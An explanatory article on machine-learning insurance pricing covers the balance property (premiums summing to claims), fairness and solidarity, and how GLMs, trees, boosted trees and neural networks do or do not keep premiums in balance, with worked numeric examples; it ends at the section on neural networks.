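# Fairness, solidarity and the balance property in machine-learning insurance pricing

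## How is an insurance premium set, and why is accurate prediction not its only test?

Insurance pricing, known as ratemaking in the United States, means deciding what each customer pays for cover before anyone knows what that customer's claims will cost. In non-life insurance (motor, home, liability and similar cover), statisticians called actuaries estimate the cost of each policy from past claims. They use these estimates to build a tariff, a rule that sets a price from a customer's recorded features. Their usual tool is the generalized linear model (GLM), a form of regression introduced in 1972. Over the past decade or so, insurers have also adopted machine-learning methods, chiefly boosted trees and neural networks, which often predict claims better.

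A tariff must meet other demands besides accurate prediction. Premiums across the portfolio (all the policies an insurer prices together) must cover the claims. Law or public policy may require low risks to carry part of the cost of high risks, and many laws forbid prices that depend on certain traits, such as sex in the European Union. These demands predate machine learning. The GLM can meet at least one of them almost by construction, but the newer models may not.

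### From claims data to a price

Suppose a 24-year-old driver in a large city insures a small hatchback. The price depends on these recorded features, called rating factors. *Semantic insurance pricing with large language models* (2026) lists driver age, vehicle characteristics, geography and claim history as the usual ones in motor insurance. The actuary uses the records of many other customers to estimate two quantities for this driver. Claim frequency is the expected number of claims in a year, say 0.10, and claim severity is the average cost of a claim, say €2,000. Their product, €200, is the pure premium, which is the expected claims cost of the policy before expenses, tax and profit.

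In symbols, let Y be the claims cost per year, N the number of claims, S the cost of a claim and X the rating factors. The pure premium is then

E[Y | X] = E[N | X] × E[S | X],

where E[Y | X] means the average of Y among policies with the features X. The multiplication is exact only if, among such policies, the size of claims has nothing to do with their number. That may fail, and *Joint Distributional Copula Regression for Insurance Claim Frequency and Severity via Boosting* (2026) models the two quantities together for this reason.

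Policies also differ in exposure, the length of time they are in force. Suppose one policy runs for a year without a claim, and another runs for three months with €1,000 in claims. The second has a yearly rate of €4,000, so a simple average of the two rates is €2,000. The insurer paid €1,000 over 1.25 years of cover, or €800 a year, which is the average when each policy is weighted by its exposure. Wüthrich (2026), in *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation*, stresses that the choice of weights matters in practice, because drivers often end a policy when they replace the car after an accident, which links short exposures to claims.

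The insurer adds loadings to the pure premium. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Statement of Principles Regarding Property and Casualty Insurance Ratemaking* (1988) lists the main ones: the cost of settling claims, commissions and other selling costs, administration, taxes, and a provision for profit and contingencies. If the loadings total €80, the invented driver pays €280.

Most insurers work with two prices. The technical premium is the insurer's most accurate internal estimate of what the policy will cost, and the commercial premium is what the customer is charged. The two can differ even before loadings. The commercial tariff is generally a simplified version of the technical one, which drops some features or uses them more coarsely (Denuit, Michaelides and Trufin, 2026, *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing*). The technical premium may also use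 a feature that the law bars from the commercial premium. If the technical premium for the young driver is €212 and the commercial premium net of loadings is €200, other policyholders cover the €12 difference, a transfer known as a cross-subsidy. The insurer keeps the technical premium partly to track these transfers.

### Four kinds of pricing model

A GLM with a log link assumes that the logarithm of the expected value is a sum of terms, one for each rating factor: log E[N | X] = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … Taking exponentials turns the sum into a product, so the tariff consists of a base rate and a list of multipliers. For the young driver, the base frequency might be 0.05, with a factor of 1.6 for age and 1.25 for the city, which gives 0.10. Anyone can read such a tariff line by line, and most commercial insurance software is designed for prices in this form. The weakness of a GLM is that the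 actuary must specify its structure in advance. If young drivers are especially dangerous in powerful cars, beyond what the two separate factors imply, the model will miss this unless someone adds a term for the combination.

A regression tree finds such combinations automatically. The fitting algorithm looks for the yes-or-no question, such as "is the driver under 26?", that best separates policies with many claims from policies with few. It then repeats the search within each resulting group until further splits no longer help. Each policy ends up in one final group, called a leaf, and its predicted claim frequency is the number of claims in that leaf divided by the leaf's total exposure. A single tree is easy to follow, but it can produce only as many prices as it has leaves, and slightly different data can lead to quite different splits.

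A boosted tree model adds up many small trees. It starts from the same prediction for everybody, fits a small tree to the remaining errors, and adds a fraction of that tree's correction to the prediction. It then repeats these steps on the new errors, sometimes hundreds or thousands of times. With too many rounds, the model begins to fit random variation in the sample, so the modeller checks its performance on data held back from the fitting and stops when that performance no longer improves. The resulting model can capture intricate patterns, but nobody can read it as a list of factors.

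A neural network passes the rating factors through several layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of its inputs, applies a simple non-linear function to them and passes the results to the next layer. The last layer usually ends in an exponential, which keeps the predicted frequency positive. Training changes the weights in small steps that reduce the prediction error. Here, too, the modeller has to stop before the model overfits. In *Assessing model calibration with boosting trees* (2026), a network trained for a fixed 100 passes over its whole learning set overfitted.

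*Is TabPFN the Silver Bullet for Insurance Pricing?* (Deprez, Verbeke and Verdonck, 2026) reports that GLMs remain the predominant method and that boosted trees are the leading machine-learning alternative. It also tested a newer kind of model, pre-trained on large collections of synthetic tables, which was competitive with the GLM on claim severity but worse on claim frequency. *Boosting insights in insurance tariff plans with tree-based machine learning methods* (2019) compared boosted trees with GLMs, single trees and random forests (averages of many trees), and boosted trees consistently performed best. As a compromise, the study suggested using boosted trees to identify which factors and combinations matter, then building those into a GLM for actual use.

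### What "accurate" means

Actuaries usually score a model on policies that played no part in fitting it. Squared error, the textbook measure, suits claims data badly, since most policies have no claims and a few have very expensive ones. The standard replacement is deviance, which comes in versions for different kinds of data. For claim frequency it is the Poisson deviance. A policy with observed frequency y and predicted frequency μ contributes

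2 × (μ − y + y log(y/μ)),

weighted by exposure, or simply 2μ if there was no claim. A lower total is better, and minimizing it is equivalent to choosing the model under which the observed claims were most probable. Suppose a model predicts 0.10 for a one-year policy. The penalty is 0.20 if the year passes without a claim and about 2.81 if there is one claim. Had the model predicted 0.20, those penalties would have been 0.40 and about 1.62. Over many policies, the true average frequency gives the lowest expected penalty.

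Wüthrich applied this measure to a well-known set of French motor liability policies. He fitted boosted trees to about 610,000 policies, tested them on 67,801 others, and compared them with a neural network and a strong GLM from earlier work.

| Model | Poisson deviance (×10⁻²) | Reduction against one rate for all |
|---|---|---|
| One rate for all | 47.967 | – |
| GLM | 45.435 | 5.3% |
| Neural network | 44.615 | 7.0% |
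| Boosted trees | 44.372 | 7.5% |

The reductions look small because luck accounts for so much of who has an accident in a given year. Even so, the gap between the network and the boosted trees is about four times its estimated sampling error.

The Gini index measures only whether a model ranks policyholders in the right order. To calculate it, the insurer sorts policyholders from the highest predicted premium to the lowest and plots the cumulative share of total claims against the cumulative share of total exposure. If the ordering is good, the curve rises steeply at first, because the policies with the highest premiums produce most of the claims. If the ordering is useless, the curve roughly follows the diagonal. The index is the area between the curve and the diagonal, divided by the same area for a perfect ordering by actual claims. A model that charges everyone the same rate scores 0,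 and the maximum is 1. *Gini Score under Ties and Case Weights* (Brauer and Wüthrich, 2025) points out that adding the same amount to every prediction leaves the score unchanged. Halving every premium also leaves it unchanged, even though the insurer could then go bankrupt.

### Why insurers price by risk

The main commercial reason for wanting accuracy is adverse selection, which occurs when people act on what they know about a risk, to the insurer's financial disadvantage. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers with an expected cost of €100 each and 1,000 with an expected cost of €300 each, and charges everyone €200, so premiums equal expected costs. A competitor then learns to tell the groups apart and offers the lower-cost group cover at €120. If that whole group leaves, the first insurer collects €200 each from customers who cost €300 each, and loses €100,000 a year until it raises its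 price. Much the same can happen without a competitor if low-risk people realize they are overpaying and go without cover.

The Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 12* (2005), which guides American actuaries when they sort customers into risk classes, describes how nineteenth-century assessment societies failed after selling life insurance at rates that disregarded age. The strength of the effect in modern markets has to be measured, and it varies with the kind of insurance.

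### The cost that nobody observes

The accuracy of an individual premium is hard to check because no one can observe a person's true expected cost. Insurers observe only actual claims, and most drivers have none in most years. Under the usual Poisson assumption, a driver with a true frequency of 0.10 claims per year has about a 90% chance of a year without a claim. At a frequency of 0.20 the chance is still about 82%, so one claim-free year does little to distinguish the two drivers.

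Denuit and colleagues write M for a policyholder's true mean cost and call it purely conceptual. An insurer can estimate only E[Y | X], the average of M over everyone with the same recorded features, whether they are careful or reckless. More data will improve that estimate but will not distinguish between two people whose recorded features are identical. Researchers can compare a prediction with the truth for a single person only in simulations, where they set the true claim frequencies and generate claims from them.

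An actuary therefore checks accuracy on groups. Ten thousand drivers with a true claim frequency of 0.10 will produce about 1,000 claims, with a standard deviation of about 32, so a model that predicts 1,100 for them is almost certainly wrong. Choosing a group involves a trade-off between what actuaries call homogeneity, which means the members are alike enough for their average to describe each of them, and credibility, which means there are enough members for the average to be stable.

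The choice of measure also determines which errors are found. On French motor data, *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) examined a GLM that predicted too few claims for the youngest drivers and too many for those aged 28 to 42. A single score for the whole portfolio would not have shown which age groups were subsidising others. Wüthrich sorted his test policies by predicted frequency into twenty bands of equal exposure. The boosted trees had better deviance than the neural network, but they looked systematically off in some of the middle bands, and the neural network seemed to match the claims in the bands slightly better.

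### The further tests, and the American standard

Premiums must also meet requirements other than accurate prediction. Balance means that premiums add up to claims, and *Autocalibration and Tweedie-dominance for Insurance Pricing with Machine Learning* (2021) found that boosted trees and neural networks trained to minimize deviance generally underestimate total claims by a significant amount. Solidarity means that some policyholders pay more than their own expected cost so that others can pay less. Limits on charges to high risks cap the premiums of people whose expected cost is very high. Non-discrimination rules out price differences based on protected characteristics, such as sex or ethnicity, even where those characteristics predict claims.

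Several of these are already part of the traditional rule of US insurance regulation, under which rates must not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. The Arizona Legislature's *20-383. Rate standards* defines rates as inadequate if they are clearly insufficient to cover projected losses and expenses in their class of business, which is a one-sided balance requirement. Rates are excessive if they are likely to yield an unreasonably high profit, or if expenses are unreasonably high for the services provided. This limits the general level of prices but does not protect a high-risk driver from a premium that is high because of high expected claims.

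The New Hampshire General Court's *Chapter 412 Regulation of Forms and Rates for Property and Casualty Insurance* contains two different rules on discrimination. The first requires accuracy, since it treats price differences as unfair if they "fail to reflect equitably the differences in expected losses and expenses", allowing for practical limits. The second bars any risk classification based on race, creed, national origin or religion, even if it would predict losses. The chapter also lets insurers average rates broadly across the members of a group policy, which leaves some room for solidarity.

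The actuarial profession read the standard more narrowly. Under the fourth of the Casualty Actuarial Society's principles, a rate meets the whole standard if it is an actuarially sound estimate of the expected future costs of an individual risk transfer. On this view, accurate prediction is enough to meet the standard. The society rescinded its statement of principles in December 2020 and reinstated it in May 2021 for reference in US-regulated ratemaking.

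### Three meanings of "fair"

To an actuary, a fair premium matches expected cost. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *Insurance Pricing*, define the actuarially fair premium as E[Y | X], the best prediction from the recorded features. Denuit and colleagues reserve the term for charging M itself, and so say that actuarial fairness is impossible in practice. The Actuarial Standards Board calls rates equitable, or fair, if differences between them reflect material differences in expected cost. Its standard lets actuaries use a rating factor that correlates with claims without showing that it causes them. *ASB Approves Exposure Draft of Proposed Revision of ASOP No. 12* describes a revision that would add a section on the potential for "unintended bias". The revision was still on the board's list of *Ongoing Exposure Drafts* in mid-2026.

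For moral philosophers, fairness concerns who ought to bear a cost. A person born with a serious illness may have a high expected cost through no choice of their own, and a premium that matches it exactly can still seem unjust. Others reply that it is no fairer to charge strangers who happen to be healthy.

Lawyers ask whether an insurer has treated people differently on a legally protected ground, and whether any exception applies. EU rules forbid insurers from basing prices directly on sex and restrict indirect ways of reaching the same result. Suppose young men in a portfolio cost the insurer an average of €260 a year, and young women with the same rating factors cost €180. An actuary would consider it fair to charge each group its own average cost, but EU law would prohibit this.

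## What is the balance property, and when does a pricing model have it?

A fitted pricing model has the balance property if its premiums, summed over the policies in the fitting data, add up exactly to the claims on those policies. In symbols,

Σ wᵢ μ̂(xᵢ) = Σ wᵢ yᵢ,

where wᵢ is the exposure of policy i, yᵢ is its observed claims cost per year of exposure, and μ̂(xᵢ) is the pure premium the model predicts from its rating factors xᵢ. The same equation applies to claim counts, with frequencies in place of costs. Wüthrich (2026), in *The Balance Property*, attaches the property to the fitting procedure. The two totals must agree for practically any data the actuary feeds in, so a lucky match on one data set is not enough. An actuary can check the equation from the insurer's own records, without knowing anybody's true expected cost.

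### The method of marginal totals

Actuaries wanted balance before they had a statistical theory that provided it. In 1960, Robert Bailey and LeRoy Simon proposed four criteria for a set of rates, the first of which was that the rates reproduce past experience for each class and overall (Mildenhall, 1999, *A Systematic Relationship Between Minimum Bias and Generalized Linear Models*).

In *Insurance Rates with Minimum Bias*, Bailey (1963) described an insurer with enough data on brick houses and enough on small houses, but too little on small brick houses to set a rate from their losses alone. He proposed relying on the larger totals, and called it "axiomatic" that premiums should equal losses for each occupancy, territory and type of construction as a whole, even though they might not match in the small cells where these categories overlap.

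In his procedure, the actuary guesses the multipliers for one factor, solves for the multipliers of another so that its fitted claim totals match the actual ones, and alternates between the two until the multipliers stop changing. For example, an invented portfolio has 100 one-year policies in each of four cells. Young urban drivers make 30 claims, and young rural, old urban and old rural drivers make 10 each. The actuary first ignores age, which gives an urban frequency of 40/200 = 0.20 and a rural frequency of 20/200 = 0.10. At those rates, the 200 young drivers would make 20 + 10 = 30 claims. They made 40, so their multiplier is 4/3. The old drivers would also make 30 but made 20, so theirs is 2/3. Another round doesn't change these numbers, so the fitted number of claims for young urban drivers is 100 × 0.20 × 4/3 = 26.7.

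| | Observed claims | Multiplicative fit | Additive fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, urban | 30 | 26.7 | 25 |
| Young, rural | 10 | 13.3 | 15 |
| Old, urban | 10 | 13.3 | 15 |
| Old, rural | 10 | 6.7 | 5 |
| All young | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| All old | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| All urban | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| All rural | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The fitted row, column and grand totals all match the claims, but the fitted value in every cell differs from the claims observed there. With only 60 claims, chance could produce gaps this large about one time in twenty. In a portfolio a hundred times larger with the same frequencies, the gaps would remain and chance could no longer plausibly explain them. They arise because young drivers in cities claim more often than the two separate multipliers imply. The additive fit, which adds an amount for each factor instead of multiplying, also matches the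 totals but gives different prices. Bailey noted that data divided in four ways might allow a thousand sets of rates with the right totals, and he chose among them by how closely they fitted the individual cells.

Jung's *On Automobile Insurance Ratemaking* (1968) independently derived Bailey's equations as the maximum-likelihood equations for claims that follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts. It also showed that the equations give correct totals even if the multiplicative model is false. Bailey and Simon's earlier method, which minimized a chi-square statistic, always produced totals that were too high. On the Canadian motor data that Jung examined, the excess was under 0.3% in every class and group. In the four-cell portfolio it would be 3%, because the method would predict 61.8 claims instead of 60.

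### Why some GLMs balance and others do not

Jung's result is a special case of one in Nelder and Wedderburn (1972), *Generalized Linear Models*, the paper that introduced the GLM. Maximum likelihood picks the coefficients that make the observed claims most probable. At that point a small change in any coefficient no longer raises the likelihood, which gives one equation per coefficient. For the coefficient of feature j the equation is

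Σ wᵢ (yᵢ − μᵢ) xᵢⱼ / [V(μᵢ) g′(μᵢ)] = 0.

Here g is the link function, such as the logarithm, and g′ is its slope. The variance function V describes how the variance of claims grows with their mean μ. V is μ for the Poisson distribution and μ² for the gamma distribution, which actuaries commonly use for claim sizes.

Each distribution has one link, called canonical, for which g′(μ) = 1/V(μ). The denominator is then 1, and the equation shrinks to

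Σ wᵢ (yᵢ − μᵢ) xᵢⱼ = 0.

The intercept is the coefficient of a feature that equals 1 for every policy, so its equation is Σ wᵢyᵢ = Σ wᵢμᵢ, which is the balance property. For a yes-or-no feature such as "young", x is 1 for young drivers and 0 for everyone else, so young drivers' total premiums equal their total claims. This is why the rows and columns of the table balance. When a factor such as age is entered as a plain number, the totals match after each policy is weighted by age, but they need not match at any particular age.

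The Poisson model with a log link meets the condition, because the slope of the logarithm is 1/μ and V(μ) is μ. For the gamma model with a log link, V(μ) g′(μ) = μ² × 1/μ = μ, and the intercept's equation becomes

Σ wᵢ (yᵢ − μᵢ)/μᵢ = 0.

The percentage errors now cancel, but the errors in euros may not, because an error of €1,000 on a claim predicted at €10,000 counts the same as an error of €100 on a claim predicted at €1,000.

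The four cells show the effect if their numbers are claim sizes. Suppose each cell has 100 claims, averaging €3,000 for young urban drivers and €1,000 in the other three cells, for a total of €600,000. A gamma GLM with a log link and no interaction term for age and region predicts averages of €2,366, €1,366, €1,366 and €789. The predicted total is about €588,700, which is 1.9% too low. More data of the same kind would not close the gap, because the gap comes from the false assumption that the effects of age and region multiply.

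Using the gamma distribution's canonical link, the reciprocal, would restore balance. But the factors would then add up on the scale of 1/μ, so the tariff would no longer be a base rate with a list of multipliers. Mildenhall observed in 1999 that actuaries had not tried this link. The same difficulty arises with the Tweedie distribution, which describes total claims cost, including the many policies with no claims. *Comparison of offset and ratio weighted regressions in tweedie models* (2025) identifies the multipliers as the advantage of the log link for this distribution too.

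Some models other than GLMs also have the balance property. In credibility theory, an insurer sets the premium of a group, such as the employees of one firm, as a weighted average of the group's own claims record and that of the whole portfolio. In their 2005 textbook on the subject, Bühlmann and Gisler recognized that balance is important for pricing and proved that a standard estimator of this type has it. In *Insurance pricing with hierarchically structured data* (2022), a study of workers' compensation insurance, linear models with random effects for industries and companies also had the property. Most GLMs with random effects do not have it, and boosted trees and neural networks can lack it too.

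### Four ways to restore balance

An actuary who wants a gamma model with multipliers must add the balance property separately. The most common method in the industry is to shift the intercept. The actuary fits the model, then divides total claims by total fitted premiums to get a ratio α. With a log link, adding log α to the intercept multiplies every premium by α. In the example, α is 1.019, so every prediction rises by 1.9% and the ratios between customers stay the same.

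Another method, quasi-likelihood, keeps the log link and fits the model as if the amounts were Poisson counts. The fitted model is balanced whatever the true distribution of claims, because balance depends only on the match between the link and the fitting formula. Nelder and Wedderburn describe how the statistician R. A. Fisher analysed skin reactions in cattle this way in 1949, although his data were measurements in millimetres, not counts. If the multiplicative form is right, the estimates still approach the true coefficients as the data grow, but less efficiently when the true variance grows with the square of the mean, because the Poisson formula then gives expensive claims too much influence.

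With constrained likelihood, the actuary keeps the gamma formula but searches only among coefficients whose premiums add up to the claims. The actuary multiplies the imbalance by an unknown number λ, adds the result to the quantity being minimized, and solves for λ and the coefficients together. This estimates the level of prices and the ratios between customers jointly, whereas an intercept shift fixes the ratios before it corrects the level. According to Wüthrich, standard software does not offer this option, though a search that starts from the ordinary fit should reach the answer quickly.

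Denuit, Robert and Wüthrich (2026), in *The Balance Property*, a sequel that appeared two months after Wüthrich's paper, proposed allocation by variance. The actuary leaves the fitted coefficients alone and divides the shortfall among the policies:

new premiumᵢ = μ̂ᵢ + (σ̂ᵢ² / Σ wⱼσ̂ⱼ²) × (total claims − total fitted premiums),

where σ̂ᵢ² is the fitted value of the variance function for policy i. Policies with more unpredictable claims absorb more of the correction. For a gamma model σ̂ᵢ² is μ̂ᵢ², so young urban drivers take 56% of the shortfall in the example.

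| Average claim (€) | Observed | Gamma fit | Intercept shift | Quasi-likelihood | Constrained likelihood | Allocation by variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, urban | 3,000 | 2,366 | 2,412 | 2,667 | 2,425 | 2,430 |
| Young, rural | 1,000 | 1,366 | 1,392 | 1,333 | 1,390 | 1,387 |
| Old, urban | 1,000 | 1,366 | 1,392 | 1,333 | 1,390 | 1,387 |
| Old, rural | 1,000 | 789 | 804 | 667 | 796 | 796 |

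All four corrected columns give the right total, apart from rounding. However, allocation by variance subtracts money if the original fit is too high, which can make a premium negative. The corrected tariff also can no longer be expressed exactly as a list of multipliers. In the example, young drivers pay 1.751 times as much as old drivers in the city and 1.743 times as much in the country. The difference is tiny here, but an insurer whose software expects one multiplier for age could not enter the tariff exactly.

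### What the corrections cost in precision

Earlier in 2026, Lindholm and Wüthrich compared the intercept shift with quasi-likelihood and found that neither is more accurate in general. Wüthrich's June paper proved that constrained likelihood is at least as accurate as both. It also contains a second new theorem, on how the constrained estimates behave in large samples. Wüthrich states that ChatGPT generated the proofs of both theorems and that he then reviewed and refined them. The August paper builds on the accuracy result.

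The yardstick in both papers is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the fitted probability distribution of claims is from the true one. Averaged over a large portfolio of n policies, it is approximately T/(2n), where T depends on the method. For an ordinary maximum-likelihood fit without any correction, T equals the number of coefficients. Each way of enforcing balance can only leave T unchanged or raise it. Write τ² for the variance of total claims and δ for the variance of the imbalance that the ordinary fit leaves behind, both on the same scale. Constrained likelihood adds δ/(τ² − δ) to T, and allocation by variance adds δ/τ². The second amount is never larger than the first and always stays below 1, so allocation by variance costs less precision than estimating one more coefficient would. The full order is

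T(allocation by variance) ≤ T(constrained likelihood) ≤ the smaller of T(intercept shift) and T(quasi-likelihood).

Denuit and colleagues point out that allocation by variance can outperform constrained likelihood only because the resulting model need not be a GLM. They recommend constrained likelihood for insurers that want to keep a GLM.

The theorems rank the methods but don't give the size of the gaps between them, which may be small. If the gamma fit in the example were the true model, T would be 3 under the formulas without a correction, about 3.005 with the intercept shift, constrained likelihood or allocation by variance, and 3.15 with quasi-likelihood. An insurer with data like these would gain almost nothing by replacing its intercept shift. The results also hold only in large samples and if the actuary has specified the variance correctly.

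No such order exists for the squared error of individual premiums. For a gamma model with a log link, the formulas in the August paper imply that allocation by variance is more precise than an intercept shift for policies with low expected costs, but less precise for policies with high expected costs. The better method for the portfolio therefore depends on its mix of policies and how much weight the insurer gives to each error.

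If the model is correct, balance never improves precision, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, and usually reduces it slightly. The reason to want balance anyway is that the model is probably wrong. In the severity example, the ordinary gamma fit would undercharge by 1.9% however many claims the insurer collected, and any of the four corrections would bring the total back to the right level. Jung made the same argument in 1968. Balance also matters commercially, because an error in the overall price level affects the insurer's whole income, while a small error in one cell may go unnoticed.

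### Sharing losses after the event

In peer-to-peer insurance, the members of a pool divide their losses among themselves once they know the amounts. Any rule for dividing the losses has to satisfy a balance equation, since the contributions must add up to the total losses. A pricing model with the balance property can therefore serve as such a rule. The pool fits the model to the year's losses and charges each member the fitted premium.

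Allocation by variance came from a rule called conditional mean risk sharing, under which each member pays the expected value of their own loss given the pool's total loss. In a large pool of independent risks, this is approximately the member's ordinary expected loss plus a share of the difference between the pool's actual and expected losses, in proportion to the variance of that member's loss. Suppose 100 members expect to lose €200 each and another 100 expect to lose €400 each, with three times the variance. The pool expects to lose €60,000 but loses €68,000. The low-risk members carry a quarter of the extra €8,000 and pay €220 each, and the high-risk members pay €460 each. If the pool instead scaled up everybody's expected loss by the same percentage, as an intercept shift does, they would pay about €227 and €453. For Poisson losses, conditional mean risk sharing is exactly this proportional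 scaling.

Wüthrich goes further and suggests that the outcome can be called fair if the model is a GLM with a canonical link. Each member then pays the estimated cost for their recorded features, and the pool shares the random variation in claims that the features cannot explain. This actuarial fairness depends on the features and the form of the model. In the four-cell portfolio, the Poisson GLM has a canonical link, but old urban drivers pay for 13.3 claims when they made 10.

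Balance alone cannot determine which pricing rule is fair, because many rules satisfy it. Wüthrich mentions the simplest, in which every member pays for exactly their own losses. The contributions add up to the total losses, but nobody is insured. A model based on recorded features avoids this because members with the same features must pay the same.

### What balance leaves open

An ordinary insurer sets its prices before the year begins, so a balanced model only guarantees that premiums match the past claims it was fitted to. Random variation in those claims therefore affects the price. In the four-cell portfolio, the 60 observed claims might have been 52 or 68 in another year with the same underlying risks. Under the Poisson assumption, the difference in claims between two such years has a standard deviation of about 11, or 18% of the fitted total. With 40,000 policies instead of 400,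 the standard deviation would be about 1.8% of the total. The insurer needs capital to absorb these differences, according to both 2026 papers.

A larger portfolio does not protect the insurer against changes after the fitting period. If repair costs rise by 8%, premiums fall €8 short for every €100 collected. A change in the mix of customers can also cause a shortfall. Suppose the number of young urban drivers doubles to 200 while the other cells stay the same. At the old claim frequencies, the portfolio will produce 90 claims, but the balanced multiplicative tariff will collect enough for only 86.7. The tariff undercharges young urban drivers, and the overpayments from young rural and old urban drivers no longer make up the difference.

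The balance property also does not determine how the total is divided among policyholders. A flat rate that covers 15 claims in each cell raises the right total, and so does a tariff that charges young urban drivers nothing and every other cell the cost of 20 claims. A GLM with a canonical link goes further and balances within each category of every factor it contains. *Autocalibration and Tweedie-dominance for Insurance Pricing with Machine Learning* connects such balance with mutuality, the principle that a group's premiums cover its members' losses, and argues that this balance helps an insurer explain its prices to customers. But the model guarantees this balance only for the categories it includes. If sex is not a rating factor, women as a group may pay more than their claims and men less, or the reverse, even when total premiums equal total claims.

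## Do trees, boosted trees and neural networks keep premiums and claims in balance?

A single regression tree has the balance property without any correction. Each leaf predicts its policies' total claims divided by their total exposure, so predicted and actual claims match in every leaf and therefore in total. A random forest comes close to balance. Boosted trees and neural networks can miss it by a wide margin. This happens in boosted trees partly because each step adds only a fraction of the new tree's correction, and in neural networks because the modeller stops training early.

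### Single trees and random forests

Trees also keep the balance when predicting claim sizes, which a gamma GLM with a log link generally does not. Every claim in a leaf has the same prediction, so the gamma formula gives every error the same weight and the best prediction is the plain average of the leaf's claims. *Boosting insights in insurance tariff plans with tree-based machine learning methods* gives this average as the leaf's total losses divided by its number of claims.

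Even so, a balanced frequency tree and a balanced severity tree can give an unbalanced pure premium when the insurer multiplies them. In the four-cell portfolio, young urban drivers make 30 claims and each other cell makes 10. If a claim costs €3,000 in the city and €1,000 in the country, total losses are €140,000. A frequency tree that splits only on age predicts 0.20 for young drivers and 0.10 for old ones. A severity tree that splits only on region predicts both average costs correctly. Both trees are balanced, but multiplying their predictions gives total losses of €120,000, which is 14% too low. This happens because the frequency tree predicts 30 claims in the city instead of 40, and city claims cost more.

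Some software also changes the leaf values. A leaf without claims would have a predicted frequency of zero, which causes a division by zero in the Poisson deviance. The R package rpart can avoid this by pulling every leaf towards the overall frequency r:

leaf frequency = (a + claims) / (a/r + exposure).

The modeller sets the strength of the pull, a. Suppose a portfolio has 100 claims in 1,000 years of exposure, so r is 0.10, and a small leaf has 5 claims in 10 years. With a = 1, the small leaf's frequency drops from 0.50 to 0.30, while the frequency in the rest of the portfolio hardly changes. The predicted total therefore falls from 100 to 98.0 claims. The tree loses balance because the pull is strongest on small leaves, and here the small leaf has the higher claim frequency. In a leaf with 1,000 expected claims, the frequency moves only a thousandth of the way towards r, so the effect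 should be negligible in a large portfolio with large leaves.

A random forest fits each tree to a random sample of policies, drawn with replacement, and averages the trees' predictions. Each tree balances on its own sample, in which some policies appear more than once and others not at all. A sample of 400 policies from the four-cell portfolio contains 60 claims on average, with a standard deviation of about 7, so one tree can easily miss the true total by 10%. Averaging 500 trees reduces this random error to about 0.3 claims but does not remove systematic errors, such as those from rpart's formula. Each tree also chooses its splits to suit its own sample, so the errors may not cancel exactly.

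### Why boosted trees tend to undershoot

A boosted model for claim frequency usually works on the logarithmic scale. In each round, the algorithm calculates, for each leaf of the new tree, the constant that would best fit the leaf's claims if added to the logarithm of its predictions. With Poisson deviance, that constant is log(Σy/Σμ), where Σy is the leaf's observed claims and Σμ its currently predicted claims. Adding the whole constant would balance the leaf. The algorithm adds only a fraction v of it, the learning rate, because small steps usually lead to better predictions. The leaf's new predicted total is therefore

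(Σμ)^(1−v) × (Σy)^v.

This formula is a weighted geometric mean of the leaf's old prediction and its actual claims. An ordinary weighted average would keep a balanced model balanced, but a geometric mean is lower whenever the two numbers differ. So if the model starts balanced and uses every policy in every round, its total prediction can never rise above the observed claims.

Suppose two leaves each predict 50 claims, their actual claims are 80 and 20, and v is 0.1. After one round, the predicted total falls from 100 to about 98. The table shows what happens if the algorithm keeps using the same two leaves.

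| Rounds | First leaf (80 claims) | Second leaf (20 claims) | Predicted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 100.0 |
| 1 | 52.4 | 45.6 | 98.0 |
| 6 | 62.3 | 32.5 | 94.9 |
| 20 | 75.6 | 22.4 | 97.9 |
| 40 | 79.4 | 20.3 | 99.7 |

The shortfall peaks after six rounds and then shrinks. Real boosting uses a different tree in each round, but the ceiling still applies. The modeller normally stops before the model fits the training data completely.

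The ceiling no longer holds if the algorithm uses a random sample of policies in each round, because a sample with more than its share of claims can push the total above it. *Boosting insights in insurance tariff plans* uses such samples, each with 75% of the training data. The total can also exceed the ceiling if a program approximates the leaf constant. Using (Σy − Σμ)/Σμ instead of the logarithm would give 100.2 claims in the first round of the example.

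Larger gaps have appeared on real data. In *Autocalibration and Tweedie-dominance for Insurance Pricing with Machine Learning*, Denuit, Charpentier and Trufin (2021) fitted a GLM and 30 boosted trees to 474,609 French motor policies and predicted annual claim frequencies for 203,404 others. The GLM's predictions averaged 0.1087 and the boosted trees' averaged 0.0820, about a quarter less. The leaf formula probably cannot explain all of this gap, because the shortfall in the two-leaf example never exceeded about 5%, even though one leaf had four times the claims of the other.

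Denuit, Charpentier and Trufin look for the cause in the deviance. They show that a model can lower its expected Poisson deviance either by making its premiums follow claims more closely or by changing the average premium, and that a very flexible model can gain so much from the closer fit that its deviance stays low even when the average premium is far off. Restoring the total by multiplying every premium by the same factor always lowers the Poisson deviance on the same data, but only slightly when the gap is small. In a portfolio with 0.10 claims per policy per year, a uniform 2% shortfall raises the deviance by less than 0.01%. An actuary who selects models by deviance alone would hardly notice it, although the insurer would lose 2% of its pure premium income.

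Multiplying all premiums by one common factor usually closes most of the overall gap between premiums and claims. *From Point to probabilistic gradient boosting for claim frequency and severity prediction* (2024) rescaled several models to match their training claims and then checked them on test data from five portfolios. Predictions from three widely used boosting programs, XGBoost, CatBoost and R's gbm, came within 2% of the test claims in 14 of 15 cases, and the GLM's came within 1.6% in all five portfolios.

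Predictions from a fourth program, LightGBM, were between 12% and 54% too low even after rescaling. On the portfolio with the 54% gap, LightGBM also had the best accuracy score in the comparison, which is hard to reconcile with predictions less than half the right size. The gap may come from how the study rescaled or weighted these predictions.

### Early stopping in neural networks

The last layer of a neural network is in effect a GLM whose inputs are the outputs of the layer before it. If training continued until no small change in the last layer's weights could reduce the loss, the equation for the intercept would hold, and a network with a canonical link would balance just as a GLM does. Modellers stop training earlier to avoid overfitting, so the equation generally does not hold.

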